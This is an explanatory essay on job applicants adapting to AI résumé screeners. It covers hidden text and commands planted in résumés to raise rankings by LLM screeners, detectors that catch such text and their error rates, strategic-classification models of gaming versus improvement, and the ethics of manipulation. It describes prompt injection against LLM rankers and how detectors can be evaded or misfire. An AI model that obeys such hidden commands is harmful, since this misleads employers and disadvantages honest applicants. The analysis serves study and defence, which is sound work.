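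The advantage shrinks as more candidates add the sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it was close to zero once about 80% of the equal candidates did so, and commands to GPT-4o-mini followed the same pattern. This is partly because a ranking has a fixed number of places, so not everyone can move up. But a small gain for each user can still mean a large loss for the few who abstain. If eight of ten equal candidates add a command and take the top eight places, each gains one place on average, while the two honest candidates drop from an average rank of 5.5 to 9.5.

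At a rate of 1%, a typical applicant who hides text competes almost entirely against people who don't. Baxi and colleagues found that applicants gain the most from hidden text under these conditions, provided that the employer's screener is susceptible to it.

It is hard to tell whether any particular screener is susceptible. Both models are now dated, and they differed so much that results for one did little to predict results for the other. The experiment used only one job posting, measured quality by years of experience, and fed the résumés directly to the model as text. A real system might first sort the résumé into fields and lose the added sentence.

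The experiment also didn't test hidden qualifications, the most common practice, which Zhang and colleagues found in over 90% of the résumés they flagged. It tested self-praise and commands. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden skills may work better than commands, because the software can file a skill under "skills" and match it to the posting but may have nowhere to put a command. This is plausible, but neither study tested it.

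Applicants' own stories are weak evidence. One recent graduate told the New York Times that they got one interview from about 60 applications with a normal résumé, and six from about 30 after adding hidden commands. Luck alone would rarely produce such a difference, but the graduate may have applied for different jobs or at a better time of year, and newspapers are more likely to report striking successes. Another applicant in the same article received five interview invitations within days, but also a rejection from a recruiter who found the hidden text.

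### How software finds text that a reader can't see

Checking only the extracted text doesn't work well. If the planner hides the word "forecasting", the software extracts the same word it would extract from a visible list of skills. Murray (2025) points out in *PhantomLint* that the same problem affects commands. An article about prompt injection may quote several commands in full view, and a detector that reads only the text will flag it.

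A better method is to compare the text in the file with the text a person would see on the page. The software extracts the text from the file, then separately makes an image of the page and reads the words in it. Any words that appear in the extracted text but not in the image are hidden. The software doesn't need to know how the applicant hid them. Murray built a tool that uses this method to look for hidden commands, and it found all of them in 26 test documents that used a variety of hiding techniques.

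Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for résumés. Their *rule-based detector* checks whether each piece of text would be visible on the page and passes anything suspicious to an LLM, which judges whether it looks like deliberate manipulation or an accident. Their *page-comparison detector* uses a model that can process both images and text to find differences between the page images and the extracted text. The rule-based detector takes just over a second and costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, compared with about 25 seconds and 1.3 cents for the page-comparison detector. The researchers used the cheaper rule-based detector for the full count, so all 2,030 flags come from it.

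### How often the detectors are wrong

To measure errors, Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on recent résumés and checked samples of the results by hand. They counted a flag as correct if the text was in the file, a reader would struggle to see it, and its content looked like an intentional attempt to influence screening.

| Which detector flagged the résumé | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
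|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 (100%) |
| Only the rule-based detector | 276 | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Only the page-comparison detector | 85 | 85 | 41 (48%) |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The rule-based detector's errors usually came from decorative text, fragments left by file-conversion software, or an unusual header or footer. The page-comparison detector sometimes reported plainly visible text as hidden.

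*Precision* is the share of flagged résumés that contain what the detector is looking for. Weighted by group size, precision is 86.1% for the rule-based detector and 92.7% for the page-comparison detector. If 86.1% holds for the full count, about 280 of the 2,030 flags are wrong, and the remaining 1,750 make up 0.89% of all the résumés.

This weakens Zhang and colleagues' claim that their 1% is a conservative lower bound because the detector must have missed some hidden text. Wrong flags also inflate the count. Among the résumés that both detectors processed, the rule-based detector flagged 793. The manual checks suggest that about 683 of those flags were right, and the page-comparison detector found another 41 cases, for a total of 724. The original count of 793 was therefore too high unless at least 70 or so more cases escaped both detectors. That is possible, since it would take only one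 miss in every 880 or so résumés that both detectors passed, and a manual check of 100 would probably not find any. So "about 1%" is a reasonable estimate, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

The 86.1% figure has two further limitations. The researchers measured it only on résumés from the candidate-matching product, so nobody knows how well it applies to older files from other systems. They also left out about a quarter of those résumés because one of the detectors failed to process them, usually because the page-comparison detector ran out of time. This mainly happened with very long résumés, especially those with tables or several columns. An academic with a 25-page CV might well face a higher risk of a false alarm, but the study can't show it.

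### Why a rare offence produces many false accusations

A *false positive* is an honest applicant whom the detector flags as a manipulator. The rule-based detector wrongly flagged about 110 of roughly 61,300 résumés without hidden manipulation, or one in 550. An individual honest applicant was therefore very unlikely to be flagged, but one flag in seven was still wrong. Honest résumés outnumber the others by about 85 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces a noticeable number of mistakes.

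Suppose a less accurate detector screens 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contain hidden text. It flags 87 of those 100, but also 5% of the 9,900 honest ones, which is 495. About 85% of its flags are therefore wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on a set with this same mix. One of them, DataSentinel, caught 87 of the 100 manipulated résumés, a *recall* of 87%. Its precision was 0.9%, so those 87 were among nearly 9,700 flagged résumés, which included roughly 9,600 of the 9,900 honest ones. Flagging every résumé would have given a slightly higher precision of 1%. The low base rate doesn't fully explain this result, because DataSentinel flagged a larger share of the honest résumés than of the manipulated ones.

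The other two, PromptArmor and PromptGuard, made only five or six false accusations each but caught just seven and five of the 100 manipulated résumés. These tools look for commands, and most of the hidden text was ordinary professional skills. The researchers had used their own detectors to choose the résumés, so the test can't fairly compare those detectors with the general tools. But it does show that an employer can't assume a general prompt-injection detector will work on job applications.

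Even a very low false-alarm rate may be too high if the detector looks only for hidden commands. Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted by a machine learning conference and got three false alarms, a rate of 0.092%, because the software had misread visible words. If that rate held for résumés, the tool would wrongly flag about 9 in every 10,000. The hireEZ data suggest that only about 7 in 10,000 contain a hidden command, so more than half of the flags would be wrong even if the tool never missed one. The false-alarm rate for résumés could easily be lower, since machine learning papers probably discuss instructions to LLMs more often. Three errors are also too few for a precise estimate.

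False positives can also make some groups look less honest than others. The rule-based detector flagged 1.29% of recent résumés from Asia and 1.01% of those from North America. It flagged 1.26% of people with master's degrees and 1.07% of those with bachelor's degrees. Zhang and colleagues warn against using such differences to judge individuals. The differences may not reflect how often people hide text, since the detector could flag applicants in one region more often if they are more likely to use conversion software that leaves stray text in the file.

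An employer can reduce the errors cheaply by running the slower detector only on résumés that the faster one has flagged. For all 2,030 flags in the study, this would have cost about $27, compared with about $2,680 for running it on every résumé. If the employer then acts only when both detectors agree, the manual checks suggest that very few flags will be wrong. They found no errors in a sample of 100, though the error rate could still be up to about 3%. This rule would also miss more manipulation. The two detectors agreed on 517 of the estimated 724 real cases in the test, so at least 29% would be missed.

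### Hidden text doesn't show who hid it

Hidden text in a résumé doesn't prove that the applicant intended to manipulate the screener. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that the team does not ascribe malicious intent to the applicants, because some may have unknowingly used templates that already contained hidden text. The manual check could still count such a résumé as a correct detection, because the text is in the file, a reader can't see it, and it looks like an attempt to influence the screener. The 100% precision for flags on which both detectors agreed would not change.

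Some recruiters treat hidden text as proof of dishonesty. One told the New York Times that she finds it almost every week and rejects the candidate each time. Detectors alone can't justify that response, because they can show only that the screening system and the recruiter received different documents. An applicant who downloaded a template with hidden text in it sees the same clean page as the recruiter and has no reason to suspect that the file contains anything else. Finding the same hidden text in many unrelated résumés would point to a shared template, but Zhang and colleagues don't report looking for this.

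## When does adapting to a screener improve the applicant, and when does it only move the score?

Most adaptation is harder to detect than hidden text. If the planner's new résumé lists demand forecasting, the line looks the same whether they took the course or made it up. *Strategic classification* is the mathematical study of decision rules whose subjects change their data in response to the rule. It starts from applicants' incentives, predicting who will make each change from the effort or money it takes and what they stand to gain.

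*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model. Its opening example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well, and so uses the number of books to decide whom to admit. Books are cheap, so parents fill the attic with unread ones, and the number no longer predicts how well children will do. The paper calls this gaming, meaning methods that break no rules but give an unintended advantage. It also calls it manipulation, in the loose mathematical sense.

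In the model, the employer first announces a rule. Each applicant knows the rule and changes their features if the benefit of being accepted outweighs the burden of changing. The employer foresees these changes and picks the rule that will lead to the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded.

### A worked example

Suppose applicants' true quality runs from 0 to 10, the job needs 6, and each applicant's score starts out equal to their true quality. Raising the score by one point costs a quarter of what the job is worth to the applicant, so nobody will pay for more than four points. Applicants who would exactly break even go ahead. (Hardt and colleagues assume that they stay put, which would only change what happens to people exactly on the line.)

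An employer who ignores adaptation sets the cutoff at 6 and accepts everyone of quality 2 or above, because an applicant of quality 2 can gain the four missing points without spending more than the job is worth. An employer who anticipates this sets the cutoff at 10, which an applicant of quality 6 can just reach. An applicant of quality 5 would have to spend more than the job is worth. Every decision is now correct, but the applicant of quality 6 has to spend the job's whole value to be recognised as qualified.

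The table adds a cutoff in between, and assumes that applicants are spread evenly over the scale.

| Cutoff | Who gets in | Share of those accepted who are unqualified | Cost to an applicant of quality 6 | Average cost to a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 and above | 50% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 8 | 4 and above | 33% | Half the job's value | An eighth of the job's value |
| 10 | 6 and above | 0% | The job's whole value | Half the job's value |

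Raising the cutoff from 6 to 10 also changes who inflates their scores, from only unqualified applicants to only qualified ones, since nobody below 6 bothers to try at the higher cutoff. A perfect detector of inflated scores would then catch only people who can do the job.

The stricter cutoff works only because raising a score takes a lot of effort. If each point took effort worth a tenth of the job's value, even an applicant of quality 0 could reach 10 without exceeding the job's value, and no cutoff on this scale would keep anyone out. Many changes to a résumé take a few minutes, so an employer can't expect to defeat them just by demanding a higher score. The example also assumes that raising a score is equally hard for everyone. If one group can raise its scores more easily than another, a single cutoff holds the two groups to different standards.

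Applicants also have to know the rule. An applicant of quality 7 who believes the cutoff is 6 will submit an honest 7 and lose the job if the cutoff is really 10. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies applicants who have to learn the rule for themselves. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the difference in prediction error between a hidden rule and an announced one, when the designer has built both to withstand gaming, and gives a condition under which hiding the rule makes predictions worse.

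A real employer doesn't know everyone's true quality, but may have records of past applicants. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm uses such records and an estimate of the effort or money each change takes to work out who would reach each possible cutoff, then picks the cutoff with the fewest mistakes. It comes close to the best possible result if a change takes only the difference between what the new features require and what the old ones did, as with buying books. Without that condition, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. On spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the algorithm beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimates were well off.

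A more basic limitation of the model for hiring is that Hardt and colleagues judge accuracy by the features people had *before* they responded to the rule. Accepting someone who went from 5 to 7 by learning to forecast therefore counts as a mistake, just like accepting someone who got there by lying.

### Effort that helps and effort that doesn't

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) distinguish effort that improves the applicant from effort that only raises the score. An applicant can prepare for an interview by learning material that will help in the job or by memorising answers found online. Either might raise the interview score, which is all the employer sees. Kleinberg and Raghavan ask whether the employer can choose a scoring rule that makes the useful preparation more worthwhile for the applicant.

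Their main example is a course with a test and homework, where students can study or cheat. Suppose every hour of studying adds 2 points to the test and 2 to the homework, while every hour of cheating adds 3 points to just one of them. Cheating raises either mark faster, but matching an hour of studying on both would take 80 minutes of cheating, 40 on each. The teacher can therefore encourage studying by balancing the weights. If both marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour of cheating adds 1.5. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating on it adds 2.4 points while studying still adds 2, so the incentive to study disappears.

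If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, 40 minutes of cheating could raise the marks as much. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could then get students to study. They also prove that whenever such a scheme can get students to study, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

For the planner, the two marks might be a résumé line that says "SQL" and a practical SQL test. Learning SQL helps with both, but anyone can add the line in seconds, so it gives applicants almost no reason to learn SQL. In this model, the employer can encourage people to learn SQL only if cheating on the test takes about as much effort as learning and the résumé line counts for very little.

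### Causes and correlates

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) express the same distinction in terms of cause and effect in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. Applicants improve when they change a feature that causes good performance, and they game the screener when they change one that is only correlated with it. In their example, a software company screens engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants who find out contribute more. If contributing makes them better engineers, they have improved. If skill leads people to contribute but contributing teaches them nothing, they have only raised their scores.

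To apply this to a whole rule, Miller and colleagues compare people's average quality before and after they respond to it. The rule encourages improvement if the average rises and gaming if it doesn't. Because the average describes the rule's overall effect and not any individual, a rule would still count as encouraging improvement if one applicant in ten learned something and the other nine padded their résumés.

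There are two problems with scoring only features that cause good performance. First, a rule can encourage improvement even if it uses no causal features. A mark on a coding test doesn't make anyone a better programmer, but people will practise if that is the easiest way to raise it. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example with a cause *X*, quality *Y* = *X* + noise, and a test result *Z* = *Y* + noise. The rule rewards only *Z*, but people still improve if raising *X* and *Z* together takes less effort than raising *Z* alone.

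The other problem is that sorting features into causal and non-causal ones assumes each feature changes in just one way, but the same visible change can have different causes. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) describes an observable feature that depends on two hidden ones, only one of which affects the outcome. Similarly, the planner could have added the forecasting line to the résumé after taking a course, or could have made it up.

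### Why encouraging improvement requires causal knowledge

Suppose the logistics company's records show that employees with a forecasting certificate perform better. The course may teach them something useful, or organised people may be more likely to take courses and would have done just as well without this one. The records fit either explanation. If the company starts awarding points for the certificate, applicants who take the course to earn those points will become better forecasters if the first explanation is right. If the second is right, they will raise their scores without getting any better at forecasting.

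Miller and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. Imagine a procedure that takes data about applicants and the cost of each change, and always finds a rule that encourages improvement if there is one. Give it the data on certificates and performance, and set the costs so that the certificate is the only thing applicants can afford to change. If the procedure finds a rule, getting the certificate must improve performance. If it reports that no such rule exists, the certificate doesn't help. Either way, it has answered the causal question. Data of this kind generally can't settle that question alone, so no procedure can reliably design for improvement from such data alone. (The proof assumes that changing a cause can always make things better in at least some way, which holds in many standard models but not all.)

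The company could find out by experiment, for example by paying for a randomly chosen half of its new forecasters to take the course. Guessing is risky even when the answer looks obvious. Miller and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that rewards for punctuality don't make employees more productive, although they sound as if they should.

This matters less to an employer that only wants to choose among this week's applicants. A certificate that is merely correlated with being organised is useful for that, as long as applicants haven't started getting it to raise their scores.

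Applicants can be wrong about causes too. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) extends this line of work to people who don't fully understand the rule or which actions lead to which results. A planner might take a worthless course, sincerely believing it will make them better at the job. On the causal account, this is gaming if it raises their score, because only the course's effects matter.

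### What happens when applicants can choose either

In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), each applicant can improve, game the rule or do nothing. The paper calls gaming "manipulation", which includes cosmetic résumé edits and cheating in exams. Improving takes more effort than gaming but usually raises the score further, and neither has a guaranteed effect.

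In their simulations, gaming takes effort worth a fifth of the value of acceptance and adds 7 to 45 points on a 100-point scale. Improvement takes effort worth three-tenths of that value and adds 45 to 85 points for an unqualified applicant. An applicant 5 points short will succeed either way, so they choose gaming, which takes less effort. At 30 points short, improvement is still certain to work, but gaming works only about 38% of the time, so they improve. With these settings, gaming is the best choice for applicants up to about 11 points short, and improvement is best from there to about 71 points. Anyone further away does nothing.

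Gaming is therefore most attractive to applicants who fall just short of the cutoff. If the employer raises the cutoff, some of them can no longer game their way in, and improvement becomes their best option. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove, under fairly specific assumptions, that an employer that anticipates adaptation sets a higher cutoff than one that doesn't. Successful gaming then falls among unqualified applicants and rises among qualified ones, as in the worked example. Both groups also improve more, unless improvement is too difficult to be worthwhile, in which case nobody improves and the higher cutoff only changes who does the gaming.

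This result is more hopeful than the worked example, but it depends on the settings. In simulations based on US credit-score data, the employer that anticipated adaptation sometimes set a *lower* cutoff when most applicants were unqualified. The model also assumes that anyone who chooses improvement becomes qualified, which overstates what most courses achieve. The simulated effects look too large as well. They are based on reports that habits such as repaying on time add 45 to 85 points to a credit score. That is roughly 8% to 15% of the common US range of 300 to 850, but the simulation moves people by 45% to 85% of the range. If the effects were as small as those reports suggest, far fewer people would find improvement worthwhile.

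Employers and applicants also keep responding to each other. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, model this with lenders and borrowers. Each lender picks a low, medium or high cutoff, unqualified borrowers either fake or improve, and successful strategies spread. Without good detection of faking, lenders tend to become strict, and good borrowers have to make changes they shouldn't need. Better detection helps, and so does telling rejected borrowers how to qualify. When strict lenders give this advice, a cycle can follow in which borrowers improve, lenders relax, faking returns, and lenders become strict again. Retraining the algorithm faster is not always better, because faking can then prevail among unqualified borrowers.

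### The applicant whom the software misreads

All of these models divide adaptation into changes that raise true quality and changes that don't. This division doesn't fit an applicant of quality 7 whom the software wrongly scores as a 5, perhaps because the parser lost several years of experience from a two-column résumé. The job requires a 6, so the software rejects them. When they simplify the layout, the software reads the file correctly and their score rises to 7.

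| What the applicant does | True quality, before and after | Score, before and after | Gap between score and true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a course that works | 5, then 7 | 5, then 7 | 0, then 0 |
| Fixes a layout that the software misread | 7, then 7 | 5, then 7 | 2, then 0 |
| Invents a skill | 5, then 5 | 5, then 7 | 0, then 2 |

Fixing a résumé's layout can raise the score in the same way as inventing a skill. Miller and colleagues' definition counts the layout fix as gaming because it changes the prediction but not the applicant. But the fix makes the prediction more accurate, unlike an invented skill. It belongs in a third category, clarification, which a split between gaming and improvement leaves out.

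Stricter cutoffs are especially hard on applicants the software scores too low. With the costs from the worked example, a cutoff of 10 keeps out every unqualified applicant, while a qualified applicant of quality 7 can normally get in by spending three-quarters of the job's value on the three missing points. But if a formatting problem makes the software score that applicant as a 5, they need five points, which would cost more than the job is worth, so they give up.

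A change that narrows the gap between score and true quality isn't necessarily clarification. The misread applicant could leave the layout alone and invent a skill worth two points, which would make the score right but the evidence for it false. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh count such cases as a benefit to the employer because a qualified person gets in, and for that one hire they are correct. But a person whose true quality is 5 and whose résumé the software already reads correctly can invent a skill just as easily, while gaining nothing from a simpler layout. An employer can therefore make clarification easier for everybody without knowing who is qualified.

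Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) come closest in this literature to describing clarification. In *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, they write that "not all strategic behavior is gaming" and call a situation *incentive-aligned* if some rule makes no more mistakes on people's adapted features than the best possible rule makes on the original ones. Suppose the software misreads ten qualified applicants as 5s instead of 7s because of their résumé layouts, and ten other applicants really are 5s. No rule based on the original scores can tell the two groups apart, so even the best one gets ten applicants wrong. Once the qualified ten fix their layouts, a cutoff of 6 gets everyone right.

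Levanon and Rosenfeld have in mind recommendation systems and search engines, whose users want accurate predictions. They put hiring in the other category because applicants want to be accepted whether or not they should be. That is true of unqualified applicants. But the definition compares only error rates and doesn't require anyone to want accuracy, so hiring could satisfy it if enough of the adaptation were clarification. None of these papers measures how much of the adaptation is clarification.

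### Applicants who copy each other

The standard model has each applicant work out the best response alone, but real applicants ask around, as the Reddit forums on recorded interviews showed. In *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) model people who change their features to resemble those of similar people the classifier accepted. This should work well if the classifier treats similar people alike, as many designers want it to for fairness. One of their examples is hiring, where candidates shape their profiles to look like those of people who got the job.

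They simulated this behaviour on seven datasets, on topics such as credit, income, diabetes and spam, but not hiring. Copying turned more rejections into acceptances than independent adaptation did. Classifiers trained on the assumption that people adapt only independently typically lost 2% to 4% of their accuracy when people copied instead. On a synthetic dataset of financial transactions, such a classifier was 76% accurate, compared with 86% for one trained on the assumption that people copy.

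It is odd that copying works better, because an applicant who knows the rule and picks the best response could always choose to look like the same accepted person. Part of the explanation may be that Lv and colleagues define copiers as always moving towards a suitable accepted person they can see, even when acceptance isn't worth the change. An independent applicant would stay put in that case.

An earlier model, by Barsotti and colleagues in 2022, suggests the opposite. As Couto and colleagues summarise it, the more people rely on imitation instead of working out their own best response, the less adaptation harms the classifier. These results needn't conflict, because they depend on how well informed the copiers are. An applicant may do better by copying a successful friend's résumé line by line than by working alone, but may do worse by following a rumour about smiling at the camera.

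Lv and colleagues also keep everyone's true label fixed, so all copying counts as manipulation. This is too broad for job applicants. If the planner's friend got hired after a forecasting course, the planner can copy the friend by taking the course (improvement), using the same simple layout (clarification), or listing the same certificate without earning it (gaming).

### Can an employer infer gaming from the data?

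A large set of résumés might show which kind of adaptation produced them, even if a single résumé doesn't. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) investigate this in *Who's Gaming the System?*, using health insurance. The US government pays private insurers more for sicker members, so insurers have a reason to report diagnoses that members don't have. This practice, called upcoding, costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year. Chang and colleagues assume that each insurer weighs the extra payment against the downsides of exaggerating, and try to estimate how reluctant each one is to exaggerate.

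They prove that which insurer exaggerates more can't be determined from the reported rates alone. In their example, 5% of one insurer's members have a condition, but the insurer reports 10%. A second insurer has a true rate of 12% and reports about 14%. The first exaggerates far more, but anyone who sees only the reports would suspect the second. Without the true rates, the data set a minimum for each insurer's reluctance to game but no maximum, so even a very high reported rate is compatible with almost no gaming.

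Under strong assumptions, the data can be used to rank insurers by their willingness to game. The method estimates what each insurer would have reported for the same patients, based on how that insurer treats similar ones. Insurers that would report more illness rank as more willing to game. This requires the data to include everything relevant about the patients, and gaming to explain all the remaining differences between insurers. If one insurer simply has better doctors who notice more illness, the method will mistake this for gaming.

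In simulations of 20 insurers that met these assumptions, the best version of the method worked fairly well. When the insurers' patients differed a lot, an auditor who checked the seven most suspicious insurers found on average 86% of the five worst offenders, compared with 52% using a standard method that looks for unusual data. When the patients were alike, the standard method did about as well.

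The test on real data is much weaker. Chang and colleagues used records for 37,893 people in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to rank US states by their diabetes diagnoses. They compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's healthcare. The strongest positive correlation was with the share of for-profit providers of outpatient physical and speech therapy (0.29, *p* = 0.036). That fits the suspicion that for-profit providers game more, but with 104 comparisons, chance alone would produce about four results at least that strong.

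The method would be harder to use on job applicants because it needs many reports from each insurer, while an applicant usually sends an employer one résumé. An employer could apply it to universities or résumé-writing services that send hundreds of applicants. But if graduates of one university listed SQL more often than similar graduates from elsewhere, the method would rank that university as more prone to gaming, even if they did so only because it teaches more SQL. The method also produces only a ranking, so one university or service would come first even if none were gaming.

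Chang and colleagues warn that their method could lead to "extraneous or weaponized accusations of gaming", and that not everyone is equally able to answer them. An insurer has lawyers and records, while a rejected applicant may never learn of the accusation. Chang and colleagues add that gaming by individuals may reflect unfair conditions more than bad character. They recommend a trial period alongside existing audits, in which the results are visible but nobody acts on them, before anyone relies on the rankings.

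## What makes an attempt to influence a screener wrong?

Outside the mathematical papers, "manipulation" is usually a criticism and usually refers to something one person does to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with tactics such as guilt trips, peer pressure, nagging, and making someone doubt their own judgment. A keyword matcher can't feel guilt or self-doubt. So if hidden text addressed to a screener is manipulation, it isn't obvious who or what the applicant is manipulating.

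### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. One view is that it bypasses the target's reason. Few real tactics bypass reason entirely, so Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Hidden text fits this definition well. But the definition leaves out clear cases of manipulation, such as a teenager openly nagging their parents for a new phone.

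A definition of manipulation that covered every non-rational influence would include too much. The encyclopedia's counterexample is dressing up for an interview, which hardly anyone would call manipulation. An interviewer can learn very little from one day's clothes about what the person is like at work, so the suit influences the interviewer without providing much of a reason.

Another view treats manipulation as trickery. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) describes beliefs, desires and emotions as levers with ideal settings. For example, beliefs should be true, and people should pay attention to the ones relevant to their decision. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Lying does this, but so can a true statement. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago persuades Othello that his wife is unfaithful largely by drawing his attention to things Iago knows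 are irrelevant.

Noggle judges whether influence is manipulative by the ideal the influencer believes in. Someone who points you towards an irrelevant fact, believing it relevant, isn't manipulating you, just as someone who sincerely tells you something false isn't lying. The same technique can therefore be manipulation or honest advice, depending on whether the person means to move you away from that ideal or towards it.

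A third view, that manipulation is pressure short of coercion, explains nagging and sulking much better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug mainly because refusing would upset the doctor. An applicant who emailed a recruiter every morning might be manipulative in this sense, but one résumé among thousands puts little pressure on anybody.

None of these accounts covers every case, and Shlomo Cohen argues that no strict definition could. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an act that prompts the accusation of manipulation and asking whether that feature is objectionable. For job applications, this works better than waiting for an agreed definition.

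### Who is the victim?

When an attempt to influence a screener is wrong, the most obvious victim is the employer rather than the screener itself. An applicant who tampers with a fit score misleads the manager who takes it as a sign of ability, just as a butcher who leans on the scale cheats the customer.

It is harder to say who has been misled when software rejects people automatically and no manager reads anything. In a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer takes him to hospital and asks the staff to admit him. The psychiatrist realizes he is pretending, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him anyway. The man has manipulated the officer by giving him a false belief. He has manipulated the psychiatrist too, but by exploiting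 the rules, or "gaming the system". Noggle hesitates to call the psychiatrist's case manipulation, because the man changed her circumstances without affecting her mind. He compares it to herding cattle rather than riding a horse.

An employer with an automated screener is like the psychiatrist in that its own procedure commits it to a result it wouldn't have chosen. But the psychiatrist knew what was happening, while the employer still believes that its shortlist reflects people's qualifications, which is false for at least one person on it. The applicant has therefore misled the employer, even if nobody there has formed an opinion about that applicant.

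The other possible answer is that the attempt wrongs the software itself. English law has moved some way in this direction. The article *The Fraud Act 2006* explains that under the older law of deception, nobody could deceive a ticket machine because it had no mind. According to the *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006), a person can now commit fraud with no human involved by making a false representation to a machine, such as by entering a number into a chip-and-PIN card reader. Even when a human is present, the offence doesn't depend on fooling them, so someone who dishonestly misuses a credit card commits it whether or not the shop is deceived. The offence requires that the person dishonestly makes a representation they know is, or might be, untrue or misleading, and intends a gain for someone or a loss to someone else.

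The law shows that someone can commit this kind of wrong without deceiving a person, but it doesn't show that software can be wronged. Baxi and colleagues wronged nobody by adding commands to synthetic résumés, because no employer was relying on the rankings and no real applicant lost a place. The same command in a real application would be wrong because people depend on the result, even though the software would process it in the same way.

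"Manipulating a screener" is therefore best understood as shorthand for wronging people through the screener, including the employer and the other applicants. The other applicants also lose out when a rival improves by taking a course, but then they lose to something the employer wanted to reward.

### Has the employer agreed to play a game?

If the employer is the victim, one defence is that it knew to expect such attempts. Albert Carr's 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" makes a general version of this argument. In extracts on the page *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, Carr compares business to poker, where a good bluff doesn't reflect badly on the player's morals. He counts deliberate misstatements, concealment of relevant facts, and exaggeration as bluffing. In a passage quoted by Vested, a consultancy, he says an executive who refuses ever to bluff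 is at "a heavy disadvantage".

A course outline, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, separates Carr's claims about what business people do and accept from the claim that they *ought* to act this way. Applicants often confuse the two when they say that everyone exaggerates on a résumé, which wouldn't make exaggerating all right even if it were true.

Later defenders fill this gap with consent, arguing that people who negotiate have tacitly agreed that they may lie and be lied to. Sherwood (2021), in *A Lie Is a Lie*, rejects this view but cites much evidence that people are lenient about such lies. A UK study covered 50 kinds of questionable consumer behaviour, six of which involved lying. Participants judged lying about one's finances when negotiating for a new car less wrong than four of the other five lies, including a false complaint that the soup was cold. In another study,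 96 MBA students played a vehicle manufacturer buying a part that they knew would be obsolete in three years. When the supplier asked how long the contract would last, 2% told the truth, 43% concealed it, and 55% lied.

Sherwood replies that if everyone had really consented, saying so out loud should make no difference. It would in hiring. An employer who added a box to its application form reading "I understand that applicants may invent their qualifications" would have no reason to read the rest of the form. The MBA study also counts against consent, because someone who had already agreed that the answer might be false would have no reason to ask how long a contract will last.

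Job applicants don't behave as if they had all accepted such a rule either. In one interview study that Melchers and colleagues reviewed, fewer than half of applicants admitted embellishing their experience. Some of the others may have lied to the researchers, but many applicants are probably trying to be accurate, and they lose out if the rest bluff.

The poker analogy has a more basic problem. Hiring is supposed to find out who can do the job, so a hiring process fails when bluffing succeeds. Poker isn't meant to find out who has the best cards, and the game is working as intended when a player bluffs with a weak hand and wins. Most people also have to look for work even if they dislike bluffing, but they don't have to play poker.

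The analogy does help with statements that nobody takes as a guarantee. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying and Deception* explains that, on Thomas Carson's definition, a speaker lies only if they *warrant* a false statement, meaning that they promise or guarantee, explicitly or implicitly, that it is true. A raise in poker guarantees nothing about the player's hand. An applicant who says they couldn't possibly accept less than a certain salary probably guarantees very little, because employers expect people to bargain. But an applicant who writes "six years of workforce scheduling" is guaranteeing the six years, and the employer would be right to feel cheated if it was two.

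Psychologists draw a similar distinction between honest and deceptive impression management, and the University of Lethbridge's *Deception in Job Interviews* describes only the honest kind as socially acceptable. So applicants may wear a suit and choose which achievements to mention. The employer has agreed to this and would probably be surprised if they didn't.

### Six possible tests

It is often unclear whether an applicant has deceived the employer or bypassed the evaluation. Six simple questions look promising as tests, though none gives the right answer every time.

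*Is the content true?* Employers act on what applicants tell them, so a false statement can mislead them whether a person or a program reads it first. Much of a résumé is also easy to check. But applicants can also mislead with true statements, which Sherwood calls paltering. The hospital planner who has used SQL twice palters if they list it in the hope that the employer will think they write queries every week. The test also can't be applied to a command to the screener, the plainest case of wrongful influence, because a command is neither true nor false.

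One test is whether the applicant would accept the recruiter seeing everything the machine sees. It builds on the idea that manipulation is hidden influence, and applicants can apply it without knowing how the screener works. It explains why hidden text is suspicious even when it is true. But a confident liar passes easily, since someone who has invented a degree wants the recruiter to see it. So does an applicant who puts a command to the screener in plain view, knowing that the software will rank the résumés before anyone reads them. The test can also misclassify legitimate behavior as manipulation. An applicant might tell the system about a disability to get extra time on an assessment, and reasonably want to keep this from the recruiter. The test should therefore apply only to material meant to raise the score.

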